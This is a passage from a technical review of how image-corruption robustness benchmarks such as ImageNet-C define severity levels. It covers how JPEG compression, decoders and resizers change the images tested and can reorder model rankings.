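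That gap accompanies a change in ranking. Under Gaussian noise, SIN has higher accuracy on ImageNet-C than SIN_IN_IN, but SIN_IN_IN has the larger area under the curve. Both are ResNet-50 models, but SIN was trained only on the repainted photographs of Stylized-ImageNet, while SIN_IN_IN was also trained on ordinary photographs. The change in ranking is consistent with accuracy curves that cross, with SIN_IN_IN better in light noise and SIN better in heavy noise. Two other models, NoisyMix and NoisyMix_new, are almost level on ImageNet-C, but NoisyMix_new has the larger area. Shen and colleagues show these scores in charts without numerical values, so it is hard to say how wide the gaps are.

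They attribute the swap to missing coverage, but their test also changes how severities are weighted. ImageNet-C's average counts every image once, so it gives the most weight to the part of the scale where its five levels fall, whereas the area under the curve weights every part equally. A change in either coverage or weighting could reverse the ranking of two models whose curves cross.

The accuracy curves of two sizes of the vision transformer DeiT cross more clearly under uniform noise, which ImageNet-C doesn't include. The larger model is more accurate up to a visual change of about 0.8, and then its accuracy falls rapidly to well below the smaller model's. Their ranking therefore depends on whether the severity levels tested lie below or above that point.

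The same happens when people are among the contestants. Shen and colleagues asked 7,718 online participants to sort images into 16 categories after seeing each for a fifth of a second. Under Gaussian noise, the three best models were more accurate than people only when the visual change was above 0.85. The researchers summarise such comparisons with two numbers:

```
HMRI = 1 - (area by which people lead) / (area under the human curve)
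MRSI = (area by which the model leads) / (area under the model's curve)
```

The human-relative model robustness index (HMRI) measures how much of human performance a model matches, and the model robustness superiority index (MRSI) measures how far it exceeds human performance. Under uniform noise, the larger DeiT has the better HMRI and the smaller one has the better MRSI, so the two indices rank the models differently when their performance curves cross.

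If x in the opening example were visual change, the area under both lines would be 60, so the area alone would not help a user choose a model for mild damage. A report therefore has to include the curve as well as the area.

VIF works for corruptions that alter pixels in place, but it can't handle geometric ones, such as elastic distortion, that move parts of the picture. Shen and colleagues used only this metric and say that future work should try others. Some parts of their curves also rest on little data. The strength of shot noise and impulse noise grows exponentially with the parameter, so random draws seldom produce mild noise, and in that range the fitted curve connects clean accuracy to the first well-filled bins with few points between them. The researchers expect this to have little effect on the area.

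Two corruptions with equal visual change, on a scale built on human vision, can be equally hard for people but not for a network. People did about equally well under Gaussian and uniform noise at any given visual change. The networks did so only up to a visual change of about 0.8, beyond which they were more accurate under uniform noise.

### One name, two strengths

The level number can't serve as the axis either, because two programs may attach it to different amounts of damage. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, researchers at the German institute Fraunhofer IOSB, measured this on photographs from COCO, a standard collection for object detection. They took corruption functions from three sources and left their settings alone. For each corruption and level, they calculated the average difference between the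 original and the corrupted image, which is its measured strength:

```
strength(c, level) = average over images x of d( x, c(x, level) )
```

Three metrics were used for d. PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, compares the images pixel by pixel and is measured in decibels, and lower values mean more damage. SSIM compares local structure. LPIPS compares the features that a neural network extracts from the two images, and higher values mean more damage.

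Two of the three sources offer a corruption called "Gaussian blur" at levels 1 to 5. They are the ImageNet-C family and the distortions used by ARNIQA, a method for rating image quality.

| Level | PSNR, ImageNet-C family | PSNR, ARNIQA | LPIPS, ImageNet-C family | LPIPS, ARNIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.5 | 50.0 | 0.171 | 0.000 |
| 2 | 24.3 | 35.6 | 0.316 | 0.026 |
| 3 | 22.9 | 27.4 | 0.402 | 0.161 |
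| 4 | 21.9 | 24.2 | 0.462 | 0.300 |
| 5 | 20.8 | 21.3 | 0.544 | 0.491 |

ARNIQA's level 1 leaves the picture practically unchanged, since its 50 decibels is the maximum value, used when there is no measurable difference. Its level 3 is about as strong as level 1 in the ImageNet-C family, and its level 4 about as strong as level 2. Over all five levels, LPIPS averages 0.20 for ARNIQA and 0.38 for the ImageNet-C family. If the accuracy of two models falls linearly as LPIPS rises and the lines cross between those averages, the two "Gaussian blur" tests rank the models in opposite orders.

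The two sets differ because they serve different purposes. Robustness researchers want a stress test that makes models fail, so they choose strong settings. Image-quality researchers want steps that a viewer can tell apart, beginning with very slight ones.

The third source imitates camera and system failures, and the LPIPS value of its fog rises from 0.155 at level 1 to 0.690 at level 5. The ImageNet-C family's fog rises from 0.206 to 0.404, so it is stronger at level 1 but much weaker at level 5. No single correction would therefore make the two programs' levels match.

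The measurements also reveal probable faults in ARNIQA. Five of its 24 distortions, including impulse noise, stay at the 50-decibel ceiling at every level. In the ImageNet-C family, impulse noise falls from 20.0 decibels at level 1 to 10.4 at level 5. A detector tested on ARNIQA's version would look perfectly robust to impulse noise because, by these measurements, the images have none. ARNIQA's linear contrast change almost destroys the picture at levels 1, 2 and 4 but barely alters it at levels 3 and 5, which looks more like a software error than a design choice.

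Measurements of corruption strength need the same care as the corruptions. By PSNR and LPIPS, ARNIQA's level 4 blur and the ImageNet-C family's level 2 blur are nearly equal in strength. Yet the reported loss of structure (1 − SSIM) is 0.202 for ARNIQA and 0.009 for the ImageNet-C family. The SSIM figures probably come from different calculations or settings, so only PSNR and LPIPS are suitable for comparing the programs here.

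### Higher levels with less damage

In the ImageNet-C family, severity levels are not evenly spaced, and a higher level is sometimes milder than a lower one. The table shows some of Becker and colleagues' measurements.

| Corruption | Metric | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic distortion | PSNR | 14.4 | 12.8 | 18.7 | 18.6 | 18.2 |
| | LPIPS | 0.424 | 0.511 | 0.207 | 0.332 | 0.404 |
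| Saturation | PSNR | 22.9 | 20.8 | 22.9 | 15.5 | 12.7 |
| | LPIPS | 0.112 | 0.187 | 0.083 | 0.256 | 0.337 |
| Spatter | PSNR | 38.7 | 24.8 | 22.5 | 19.1 | 16.9 |
| | LPIPS | 0.030 | 0.178 | 0.264 | 0.312 | 0.394 |
| Glass blur | PSNR | 23.5 | 23.7 | 20.9 | 21.3 | 20.8 |
| | LPIPS | 0.249 | 0.309 | 0.418 | 0.441 | 0.491 |

Elastic distortion is strongest at level 2, and level 5 is milder than level 1 by both metrics, so testing only at level 5 would miss the hardest case. Becker and colleagues explain that some low levels shift large parts of the image further than higher levels do. Saturation is mildest at level 3 by LPIPS, probably because the first two levels reduce the colour and the others increase it. Spatter loses 13.9 decibels between levels 1 and 2 but only 2.3 between levels 2 and 3, so its first two levels are almost different tests.

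For glass blur, LPIPS rises at every level, but by PSNR, level 2 is slightly milder than level 1 and level 4 is milder than level 3. The metrics disagree even more across corruptions. Level 1 fog changes the pixels more than level 3 Gaussian noise does (a PSNR of 13.9 against 15.8 decibels), but by LPIPS the noise is more than twice as strong (0.513 against 0.206). Fog mostly washes out the whole picture smoothly, whereas noise destroys its fine texture. A claim that two corruptions are equally severe therefore means little without a named metric.

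The level number is even less informative about the relative strength of different corruptions. Gaussian noise at level 1 has an LPIPS of 0.329, higher than pixelation at level 4 (0.295). A tester who uses level 3 to compare "moderate noise" with "moderate pixelation" is comparing an LPIPS of 0.513 with one of 0.227.

Becker and colleagues also ran an object detector, YOLOv10, on all the corrupted images. At the same level, the ImageNet-C family generally reduced its accuracy more than the ARNIQA distortions did. They repeated the test with YOLOv9, YOLO11 and RT-DETR, which they present as a check on whether the trends persisted rather than a comparison of detectors. The study is strong evidence that corruptions with the same level number can do unequal damage, but it doesn't establish that this changes how the detectors rank. The elastic distortion scores need caution because the ground-truth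 boxes aren't moved to match the distorted picture, so part of the lost accuracy comes from boxes that no longer fit.

The researchers' software can translate severity levels between programs by choosing the level whose measured strength is nearest to a target. The match is rough because there are only five levels to choose from. Matching ARNIQA's blur to the five levels of the ImageNet-C family would select ARNIQA's levels 3, 4, 5, 5 and 5 by LPIPS, or 3, 4, 4, 5 and 5 by PSNR. A finer match would need parameter values between the existing levels, and beyond level 5 for the strongest blur.

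### The levels that testers use

Published tests often leave out part of the five-level grid. Papers on test-time adaptation, in which a model adjusts itself to the test images, frequently use only the highest level, as *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* does. This cuts computing by four fifths and leaves the most room for improvement, since models make the most errors at that level. But a method that adapts aggressively could do better than others on badly damaged images and worse on slightly damaged ones, and a test at one level can't detect that.

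*SwordBench* leaves out level 5, so it has no level in common with a test that uses only level 5. It first plotted how much accuracy the model CLIP lost at each level. Gaussian noise visibly reduced CLIP's accuracy from level 3 and shot noise from level 4, and the final tests on these two corruptions use level 4. The choice of level therefore depends on CLIP's errors, and a different level would have made sense for a model that fails at lower or higher levels.

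Publishing the parameters makes such choices visible. Hasan and Peng (2026), in *CrowdCC*, a test of models that count the people in a photograph, list the settings of 23 corruptions at three levels called Light, Moderate and High. They set them in four ways:

- Ordinary camera and transmission controls have plain values. Low light, for instance, multiplies the exposure by 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2.
- Six corruptions scale with the crowd. The length of motion blur is 5%, 15% or 25% of the typical distance between neighbouring heads.
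- Rain and snow have to stay within the range of real weather photographs. On two appearance statistics for each, every level must lie between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the real images.
- The researchers also looked through corrupted training images to check that the heads they count were still visible.

The second method deals with the problem of scale that Risse and colleagues described for attacks. Heads are typically 17 pixels apart in one of the four data sets and 33 to 35 pixels apart in the other three. High motion blur is therefore about 4 pixels long in the first and 8 or 9 in the others. A fixed blur of 8 pixels would smear heads together in the dense pictures but leave many separate in the rest.

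A published table of settings also shows when similar severity labels refer to different strengths. Gaussian noise at CrowdCC's High level has a standard deviation of 0.05, compared with 0.08 at level 1 in YAMLE's copy of the ImageNet-C code. If both use the same brightness scale, CrowdCC's High is milder than YAMLE's lowest level. Yet Gaussian noise was the fourth most harmful of the 23 corruptions for the counting models, raising their error by 82% on average. A range chosen for large, centred objects would have skipped the strengths at which these models already fail.

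Hasan and Peng warn that their levels rank intensity within each corruption but don't make different corruptions equally strong. Averaged over models and data sets, the error rises with the level for all 23 corruptions, but at very different rates. Defocus of the distant part of the crowd raises the error by 17.7% at Light and 181.9% at High. The average increase over the three levels is 98.75%, which implies about 97% at Moderate, so High supplies some 61% of that corruption's total. Several other corruptions differ much less between levels. A plain average over all settings therefore depends disproportionately on High defocus, much as a corruption error does on the severe levels.

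### Four ways to space levels

A tester can space severity levels evenly by the corruption's parameter, by visual change or by a reference model's errors, or can set them by how often each strength occurs in use. The invented models A and B show how much this choice matters. Let x now be the corruption's parameter. Suppose that visual change equals the square root of x, so small settings already alter the picture a lot, and that the reference model's extra error grows with the square of x, so that error stays small until the corruption is heavy. The first three methods each use five levels, at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the method's own scale. The fourth assumes a camera for which 70% of images have a strength of 0.1, 20% have 0.4 and 10% have 0.9.

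| Levels spaced by | Average x | Accuracy of A (%) | Accuracy of B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter | 0.50 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| Visual change | 0.33 | 70.2 | 66.8 |
| Reference model's error | 0.67 | 49.7 | 53.1 |
| Frequency in use | 0.24 | 75.6 | 70.4 |

All four grids are defensible, and they produce a tie, two wins for A and one for B.

Spacing severity levels by parameter is the easiest method to repeat, because anyone with the same code and values can make the same kind of image. Some parameters, such as exposure, also have a physical meaning. But equal steps in a parameter can cause very unequal steps in damage, as with the noise functions of Shen and colleagues, and the same parameter value can harm one image more than another.

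Spacing severity levels by visual change makes tests from different programs easier to align and allows for differences between images. But the spacing depends on the metric, and PSNR and LPIPS differ even on which of two corruptions is stronger. Becker and colleagues therefore call their measurements descriptive and don't treat them as estimates of how hard an image is for a model.

Spacing levels by error accounts for difficulty directly, so a test doesn't waste levels on corruption that affects no model or makes every model fail. Li and colleagues set the top level of LAION-C in a similar way. With this method, though, the levels depend on the reference model used to set them. A reference that fails at low noise would produce only mild noise levels, which suits a model like A.

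For a general benchmark, visual change is the most reasonable of these three, as long as the tester also publishes the parameters and the accuracy at each level. The parameters let others recreate the images, and the accuracies show whether any curves cross. If one model is ahead at every tested level, no reweighting of those levels can reverse the order, although testing other strengths might.

If testers know how often each corruption and severity occurs in use, those frequencies are the best basis for the levels and for the weights of whole corruptions. Shen and colleagues note that their even weighting is optional and that a model used in the Arctic might need more weight on heavy snow. Where the frequencies are unknown, CrowdCC's weather check is a partial substitute. It keeps rain and snow within a realistic range but does not measure how often each strength occurs. Hasan and Peng add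 that the check compares only a few appearance statistics, so models may still rank differently in real weather.

However, users may not need precise frequencies. To choose between A and B, they only need to know whether the damage in their images will average above or below half the scale.

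## Corrupted images in memory and saved as JPEG files

Even when the corruption, severity level and parameters are the same, the test images differ depending on whether a tester uses the JPEG files that Hendrycks and Dietterich released or corrupts the images in memory. People can hardly tell the two versions apart, but a model's accuracy can differ greatly between them. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) describes a network that classified 57% of images correctly under the strongest Gaussian noise when the images were corrupted in memory, but only 10% on the released files.

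### What JPEG compression does to noise

JPEG compression shrinks a picture file by discarding detail that people are unlikely to miss. It has four main steps:

1. Colour conversion. The software turns the red, green and blue values into one brightness channel and two colour channels.
2. Chroma subsampling. It lowers the resolution of the two colour channels, most often by half in each direction, because the eye is less sensitive to fine colour detail than to fine changes in brightness.
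3. Block transform. It cuts each channel into blocks of 8 × 8 values and rewrites every block as a mixture of 64 fixed patterns, from a uniform patch to a fine checkerboard. Each pattern gets a number, its coefficient, for how much of it the block contains.
4. Quantisation. It divides each coefficient by a step size and rounds the result to a whole number. The steps are generally larger for the finer patterns, and they all grow as the compression gets heavier.

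```
stored   = round( coefficient / step )
restored = stored * step
```

In the JPEG standard's example table for medium quality, the quantization step is 16 for the uniform patch and 99 for the finest pattern. A coefficient of 415 for the uniform patch is stored as 26 and decoded as 416. For the finest pattern, a coefficient of 40 is stored as 0 and lost, while one of 60 is stored as 1 and decoded as 99.

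Gaussian noise changes every pixel independently, which spreads it evenly over all 64 patterns, so much of it falls in the patterns that JPEG rounds most coarsely. Colour subsampling also averages four independent values, which halves the strength of the colour noise and gives all four pixels the same colour shift. The noise in the saved file is therefore no longer independent from pixel to pixel. *DiffEM* (2025), a method for training image generators on damaged pictures, treats JPEG damage as a separate problem because JPEG artefacts have a structure that added noise can't imitate. Its JPEG experiment used far heavier compression than ImageNet-C does.

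A change in brightness varies slowly across the picture, so it mostly affects the coarse patterns and survives compression well. Loss of contrast shrinks the picture's detail before JPEG rounds it, which can erase that detail. With a quantization step of 20, a coefficient of 60 is stored as 3 and restored as 60. If the corruption first cuts the contrast to a tenth, the coefficient becomes 6 and rounds to 0.

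How much of this happens depends on the JPEG quality setting. The front page of Hendrycks and Dietterich's code repository doesn't list it, so anyone who wants to make matching files has to find it in the code that generated the originals.

### A lead that shrinks on the files

Ford and colleagues trained Inception v3, a convolutional image classifier, once on ordinary ImageNet pictures and once with fresh Gaussian noise added to every picture. They chose the noise's standard deviation at random, up to 0.4, so the training range includes the strongest noise in ImageNet-C (0.38 in YAMLE's copy of the code). On clean images, the ordinary network is slightly more accurate, at 75.9% against 74.2%.

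The noise-trained network is the one that drops from 57% to 10%. In one example, it labels a noisy picture "space shuttle" with 99% confidence when the picture is kept in memory, and "submarine" with 52% confidence after JPEG compression.

Averaged over the benchmark's corruptions except Gaussian noise, the noise-trained network leads by 7.6 points in memory (52.6% against 45.0%) and by 3.9 points on the files (42.7% against 38.8%). The in-memory average also leaves out motion blur, snow and frost, because Ford and colleagues had trouble installing some of the software that the corruption code needs. It therefore covers 11 corruptions, while the file average covers 14. The table below compares the two over the 11 shared corruptions, in percent.

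| | Ordinary, in memory | Noise-trained, in memory | Lead | Ordinary, files | Noise-trained, files | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 38.7 | 67.5 | 28.8 | 34.3 | 38.8 | 4.5 |
| Impulse noise | 38.0 | 66.4 | 28.4 | 34.7 | 37.7 | 3.0 |
| Average of the other nine | 46.4 | 49.4 | 3.0 | 41.2 | 45.1 | 3.9 |
| Average of all 11 | 45.0 | 52.6 | 7.6 | 40.0 | 43.8 | 3.9 |

The noise-trained network's lead still falls to 3.9, so the missing corruptions don't explain the drop. The whole decline comes from the two noises. On the other nine corruptions, its lead is slightly larger on the JPEG files than on the images in memory.

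### Fog and contrast change sides

Fog and contrast account for most of that small gain. Ford and colleagues list the accuracy of both networks at each severity level, here rounded to one decimal:

| Corruption and level | Ordinary, in memory | Noise-trained, in memory | Ordinary, files | Noise-trained, files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast 1 | 68.2 | 66.5 | 62.5 | 63.9 |
| Contrast 2 | 63.4 | 60.6 | 55.6 | 57.3 |
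| Contrast 3 | 53.9 | 47.6 | 42.0 | 42.4 |
| Contrast 4 | 30.7 | 17.3 | 16.2 | 13.1 |
| Contrast 5 | 9.7 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 2.1 |
| Fog 1 | 67.3 | 65.1 | 61.3 | 62.9 |
| Fog 2 | 63.8 | 60.4 | 56.5 | 57.7 |
| Fog 3 | 59.5 | 53.8 | 51.2 | 51.3 |
| Fog 4 | 58.1 | 51.3 | 50.1 | 49.3 |
| Fog 5 | 51.0 | 39.6 | 42.9 | 40.3 |

The ordinary network leads at all ten settings when the images are corrupted in memory, but the noise-trained network leads at six of them, levels 1 to 3 of both corruptions, when the images are saved as JPEG files. Those six leads range from 0.1 points (about 50 of 50,000 images, at fog level 3) to 1.7 points. Averaged over the five levels, the ordinary network still leads on both corruptions, but by only 0.1 to 0.2 points on the files, compared with about 6 in memory.

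The in-memory result agrees better with CIFAR-10-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich released as uncompressed arrays of pixel values. On that dataset, Ford and colleagues found that an ordinary network was more accurate than two noise-trained ones at every level of fog and contrast. Averaged over the levels, the ordinary network classified 92.2% of images correctly under altered contrast, and the better noise-trained network 58.9%. Noise training seems to reduce accuracy on these corruptions, and testing on the compressed files largely hides the loss.

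A likely reason is that noise training teaches a network to rely less on fine detail. In *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation*, Lopes, Yin and colleagues (2019) found that networks trained on Gaussian noise perform poorly when they see only the fine detail of a picture. Such a network should therefore lose less accuracy when compression removes fine detail from a low-contrast image. At contrast level 4, saving the images as JPEG files lowers the ordinary network's accuracy by 14.5 points and the noise-trained network's by 4.2. On noisy images the noise-trained network loses more, probably because it learned to handle noise that is independent at each pixel, and compression changes that noise. None of these studies tests the explanation directly.

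### Was compression the only difference?

Ford and colleagues attribute the collapse under Gaussian noise entirely to compression artefacts, but their figures for other corruptions suggest that something else may also have changed. On the JPEG corruption, the ordinary network's accuracy falls from 56.2% in memory to 50.0% on the saved files, even though a second, light compression should hardly alter images that are already heavily compressed. On elastic distortion, its accuracy is one point higher on the files.

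Image size is one possible explanation. The standard ImageNet-C images are 224 pixels on each side, while Inception v3 normally takes 299-pixel images, and Hendrycks and Dietterich also made an Inception-sized edition. Ford and colleagues don't state which size they used, but one of their figures allows an estimate. Noise with standard deviation s typically moves an image of n values a distance of s × √n. They report a distance of 31.4 for s = 0.08, which implies about 154,000 values, or a colour image about 227 pixels on each side. At 299 pixels, the distance would be 41.4. They therefore seem to have used images of nearly the standard size for that figure, though it doesn't cover the benchmark test itself.

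The 57% and 10% are best read as the effect of switching from one whole procedure to the other. Compression is probably the main cause, since accuracy falls much further under noise than under any other corruption.

The size of the collapse also depends on how the network was trained. *Appendix to Increasing the robustness of DNNs against image corruptions* reports results on the released files for a noise-resistant Inception v3 that Rusak and colleagues trained. This network classifies 60.8% of images correctly under Gaussian noise, compared with 40.3% for Ford and colleagues' network. Rusak and colleagues retrained an already trained network on batches that were half clean and half noisy, with a single noise strength, while Ford and colleagues trained from scratch and varied the strength. Compression therefore doesn't always cancel the benefit of noise training, but it can change a ranking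 because it reduces one noise-trained network's accuracy much more than another's.

### Why scores from the two versions don't mix

Averaged over the five levels of Gaussian noise, Ford and colleagues' noise-trained network scores 27 points higher than their ordinary network on images corrupted in memory, but only 4 points higher on images saved as JPEG files. A reader who compared the ordinary network's score in memory with the noise-trained network's score on the files would wrongly conclude that training on noise does nothing against noise, because both scores are 40.3%.

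The same mistake can reverse a comparison between papers. On the 11 shared corruptions, Ford and colleagues' noise-trained network averages 52.6% in memory, and Rusak and colleagues' network averages 50.8% on the JPEG files. When both networks are tested on the files, Rusak and colleagues' network leads by 50.8% to 43.8%.

Computing mCE adds a second problem, because each model's errors are divided by AlexNet's, and AlexNet's published errors were measured on the JPEG files. AlexNet's published error on Gaussian noise is 88.6%. The noise-trained Inception v3 has a CE of 67 on that corruption if its own error is also measured on the files, but 37 if its error is measured in memory and divided by the published AlexNet figure. Recomputing AlexNet's errors in memory makes the ratio consistent, but it also changes the weight of each corruption, so the new mCE still isn't comparable with the old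 one.

Lopes and colleagues report both kinds of score for the same models. Their "Original mCE" uses the released files and AlexNet's errors. Their other mCE uses 12 corruptions without the extra compression and divides by the errors of an ordinary ResNet-50. The reference and the list of corruptions therefore change together with the compression. Their CE values for individual corruptions make it possible to separate these changes, by recalculating the scores on the files with ResNet-50 as the reference (lower is better):

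| Model | Files, AlexNet as reference | Files, ResNet-50 as reference | No extra compression, ResNet-50 as reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 75.3 | 100 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, Patch Gaussian | 71.4 | 94.8 | 87.2 |
| ResNet-200, ordinary training | 67.5 | 89.4 | 88.1 |

On the JPEG files, the deeper ResNet-200 beats the ResNet-50 trained with Patch Gaussian, which adds patches of noise to training images. Without the extra compression, the ResNet-50 is narrowly ahead. The reference model doesn't explain this reversal, since ResNet-200 still leads by 5.4 points in the middle column. The missing corruptions don't explain it either, since ResNet-200 leads by about four points or more on the files whichever three of the 15 are removed. That leaves the compression and any other differences between the two sets of images. Patch Gaussian also appears to help ResNet-50 two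 and a half times as much without the extra compression, by 12.8 points instead of 5.2.

In the ranking discussed earlier, Mintun and colleagues corrupted the ImageNet-C images in memory and found Patch Gaussian and AugMix nearly tied, 8.8 and 8.9 points better than the baseline. In the figures that Rusak and colleagues collected for the released JPEG files, Patch Gaussian gains about 5 points over an ordinary ResNet-50 and AugMix about 9. The two comparisons use separately trained networks, so part of the difference may come from training. Still, the difference is in the direction one would expect if compression weakens the benefit of training on noise, and the two methods would probably not have tied on the files.

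### What testers did next

Ford and colleagues asked later researchers to distinguish carefully between corrupted images computed in memory and those saved as JPEG files. Hendrycks and Dietterich write in their benchmark's repository that using the released JPEGs is "strongly prefered" to computing corruptions in memory, so that evaluation is "deterministic and consistent". On its leaderboard for ResNet-50 models and 224-pixel images, they also warn that the networks of Lopes and colleagues started from a weaker baseline, with an mCE of 80.6 instead of 76.7. But Lopes and colleagues' 2019 paper gives their baseline as 75.3, so even the score of an ordinary ResNet-50 needs checking.

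In *CEB Improves Model Robustness*, Fischer and Alemi (2020) mention that researchers use slightly different pipelines for ImageNet-C. Fischer and Alemi take both their AlexNet errors and their version of the data from an earlier paper by Yin and colleagues. Their model errors and the AlexNet errors they divide them by therefore come from the same version of the data, but a reader has to open the earlier paper to learn which images the models saw.

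Taori and colleagues treated the in-memory and saved JPEG versions of a corruption as separate tests. Their collection has 38 corruption columns for 20 kinds of corruption because 18 kinds appear both in memory and on disk. Greyscale appears only in memory, and glass blur only on disk. The in-memory versions are their own fast rewrites for graphics processors, so a gap between paired columns can come from the new code as well as from the compression.

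Other papers don't specify whether the images were corrupted in memory or loaded from saved JPEG files. The ImageNet-C entry in *SwordBench*, for example, lists the corruptions, severity levels and number of random seeds, but not the source of the images. The source matters most for Gaussian noise and shot noise, two of the main corruptions in the entry.

### Files or memory

With saved JPEG files, everyone tests on the same images. Nobody has to install the corruption software, which Ford and colleagues could not get to work for three of the 15 corruptions, and scores do not change with new draws of random noise. The files also allow comparison with the largest body of published results. However, JPEG compression adds a second corruption, which affects some models more than others.

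In-memory evaluation isolates the corruption being tested and works at any image size. It is better for testing whether a training method protects against Gaussian noise itself. But the results then depend on the image library versions, the random numbers and the implementation. Even TensorFlow's ready-made version, which Lopes and colleagues used to avoid the extra compression, later needed a correction to its file encoding.

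A benchmark can be repeatable without JPEG. CIFAR-10-C is a fixed set of images stored as raw arrays, which is practical because the images are small. Storing ImageNet-C's 3.75 million images of 224 × 224 pixels the same way would take about 560 gigabytes, which is inconvenient to download but no longer prohibitive for most laboratories.

JPEG compression, the second corruption, arguably belongs in the test too. In a real camera, the sensor produces the noise first and the software then usually saves the picture as a JPEG, so noise followed by compression is closer to what a deployed model receives than noise alone. By that reasoning, the 10% may be a better warning to a user than the 57%. The argument holds only if the compression resembles the camera's, and Hendrycks and Dietterich chose one setting for all images. A tester who knows the camera's quality setting can corrupt the images in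 memory, compress them at that setting, and rank the models on the results.

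## Image decoding, resizing and cropping

Two programs can decode, resize and crop the same photograph correctly and still produce different pixels.

### Why two programs produce different pixels

Decoding reverses the steps of JPEG compression. In the inverse transform, the software rebuilds each block by adding up 64 patterns, each multiplied by its stored amount. The sums are rarely whole numbers, so the software rounds them. Some libraries also use a faster, less exact version of the calculation.

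Next, the decoder restores the subsampled colour channels to full size. If two neighbouring stored values are 100 and 140, one decoder repeats each value, giving 100, 100, 140, 140 along the row, while another blends them, giving 100, 110, 130, 140. Such differences are largest at the edges of coloured objects.

Finally, the software converts brightness and colour back into red, green and blue. *SysNoise* includes two versions of this conversion, one exact and one in whole-number arithmetic. For red they are:

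```
exact:        red = round( 1.164383*(Y - 16) + 1.596027*(V - 128) )
whole-number: red = floor( (298*(Y - 16) + 409*(V - 128) + 128) / 256 )
```

When a pixel's brightness (Y) is 39 and one of its two colour channels (V) is 228, one colour conversion gives 186 and another gives 187. *MLModelScope* (Dakkak, Li and colleagues, 2020) compared Pillow and OpenCV, two widely used image libraries, and found that their colour conversions disagree, mostly at edges.

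Resizing leaves more choices open, including the interpolation kernel, which is the rule for how much each original pixel contributes to a new one. Nearest-neighbour copies a single pixel, bilinear takes a distance-weighted average of the four closest, and bicubic uses sixteen. Libraries can produce different results even with kernels of the same name. In an ImageNet-S test, shrinking a small black-and-white image with nearest-neighbour gave an entirely black result in Pillow and an entirely white one in OpenCV, because the two libraries copied different pixels.

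Resizing programs also differ in where they place the new pixels. In *A Unified Theory of Image Scaling*, Shocher (2026) gives the example of shrinking a row of six pixels to three at a scale of 0.47. One common shortcut shifts the picture by 0.19 pixels, and another shifts it by 0.37 pixels in the opposite direction.

The largest differences come from antialiasing, which means widening the kernel when an image shrinks. For example, suppose a row of black pixels (0) has a white one (100) in every fourth place and is reduced to a quarter of its length. A bilinear kernel of fixed width averages only the middle two pixels of each group of four, so the new row is all 50 or all 0, depending on where the white pixels are. A kernel four times as wide gives 25, the true average, in every case. According to Shocher, Pillow widens its kernels, scikit-image blurs the image first, and OpenCV's bicubic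 method keeps a fixed width. PyTorch widens the kernel when the user turns antialiasing on.

This problem became well known through the scoring of image generators. The usual score, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), compares the features a network extracts from real and generated pictures, and is 0 for identical sets. Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021), in *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, resized one set of real photographs with Pillow's bicubic method and again with PyTorch's fixed-width bilinear method. The FID between the two copies was 4.4, while the scores of recent generators typically differed by less than 1. StyleGAN2's FID rose from 2.98 to 7.45 when only its pictures were resized with the PyTorch method. When the real and generated pictures were resized the same way, the score depended little on the method (2.98 with Pillow, 2.75 with PyTorch). Even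 so, Parmar and colleagues found that the choice of method could change which model looked best.

### ImageNet-S: thirteen networks keep their order

The ImageNet-S dataset, from *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise*, covers three decoders (Pillow, OpenCV and FFmpeg) and three resizing kernels (nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic), with Pillow's and OpenCV's versions of each kernel. The researchers varied one step at a time and saved the results as raw arrays to avoid a second compression. They tested 13 ResNet, MobileNetV2 and RegNetX networks on clean images, and added Nvidia's DALI decoder.

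Switching among Pillow, OpenCV and FFmpeg changes no network's accuracy by more than 0.04 points. DALI raises every network's accuracy, by between 0.7 points (ResNet-101) and 2.0 points (the smallest MobileNetV2). The gaps between the networks are large enough that all four decoders still give the same ranking (Kendall's tau is 1).

Each network's accuracy differs by 1.2 to 2.0 points between its best and worst resizer. All 13 networks do best with OpenCV's bilinear method. Only one of the 78 pairs of networks changes order. ResNet-34 overtakes RegNetX-800M by about 0.03 points (15 to 17 of the 50,000 images) when either library uses nearest-neighbour resizing, and Kendall's tau between the rankings is still 0.97.

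A second experiment in the same paper suggests that a decoder's name alone is not a reliable guide to its effect. A ResNet-50 trained on Pillow-decoded images loses 1.1 points on FFmpeg-decoded ones, although FFmpeg made almost no difference to the 13 networks. The paper doesn't explain this, but the FFmpeg settings probably differed between the two experiments.

The order is less stable when models differ in how they were trained. The researchers also tested versions of ResNet-50 with adversarial training, meaning they were trained on images that an attacker had altered within a fixed limit. The table gives accuracy in percent for the ordinary version and two of the adversarially trained ones.

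| ResNet-50 training | Pillow bilinear | OpenCV bilinear | Pillow nearest-neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.6 | 74.3 | 70.6 |
| Adversarial, limit 0.03 | 75.5 | 74.6 | 71.6 |
| Adversarial, limit 0.25 | 73.7 | 73.4 | 71.4 |

The ordinary network ranks first, second or last, depending on the resizer. It leads the network with the larger limit by 1.9 points with one resizer and trails it by 0.8 with another. Adversarial training probably makes a network less sensitive to small pixel changes, so its score drops less when the resizer changes.

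### SysNoise: small changes among 26 classifiers

*SysNoise* tests 26 classifiers, including six transformers, all trained on images prepared with DALI. The accuracies of its four MobileNetV2 networks match the DALI column of ImageNet-S, so the two papers almost certainly tested the same four networks. The ImageNet-S paper, however, describes its models as trained on Pillow images. DALI's advantage in that paper may exist only because the networks were trained on DALI's output.

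The researchers report each classifier's average accuracy loss with the other three decoders and with up to 11 resizing methods. Subtracting these losses from the original accuracies gives an approximate new ranking.

| What changes | Loss in accuracy (points) | Inverted pairs out of 325 | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder | 0.1 to 2.0 | 4 | 0.98 |
| Resizer | 0.2 to 4.0 | 8 | 0.95 |
| Colour conversion | 0.05 to 1.2 | 1 | 0.99 |

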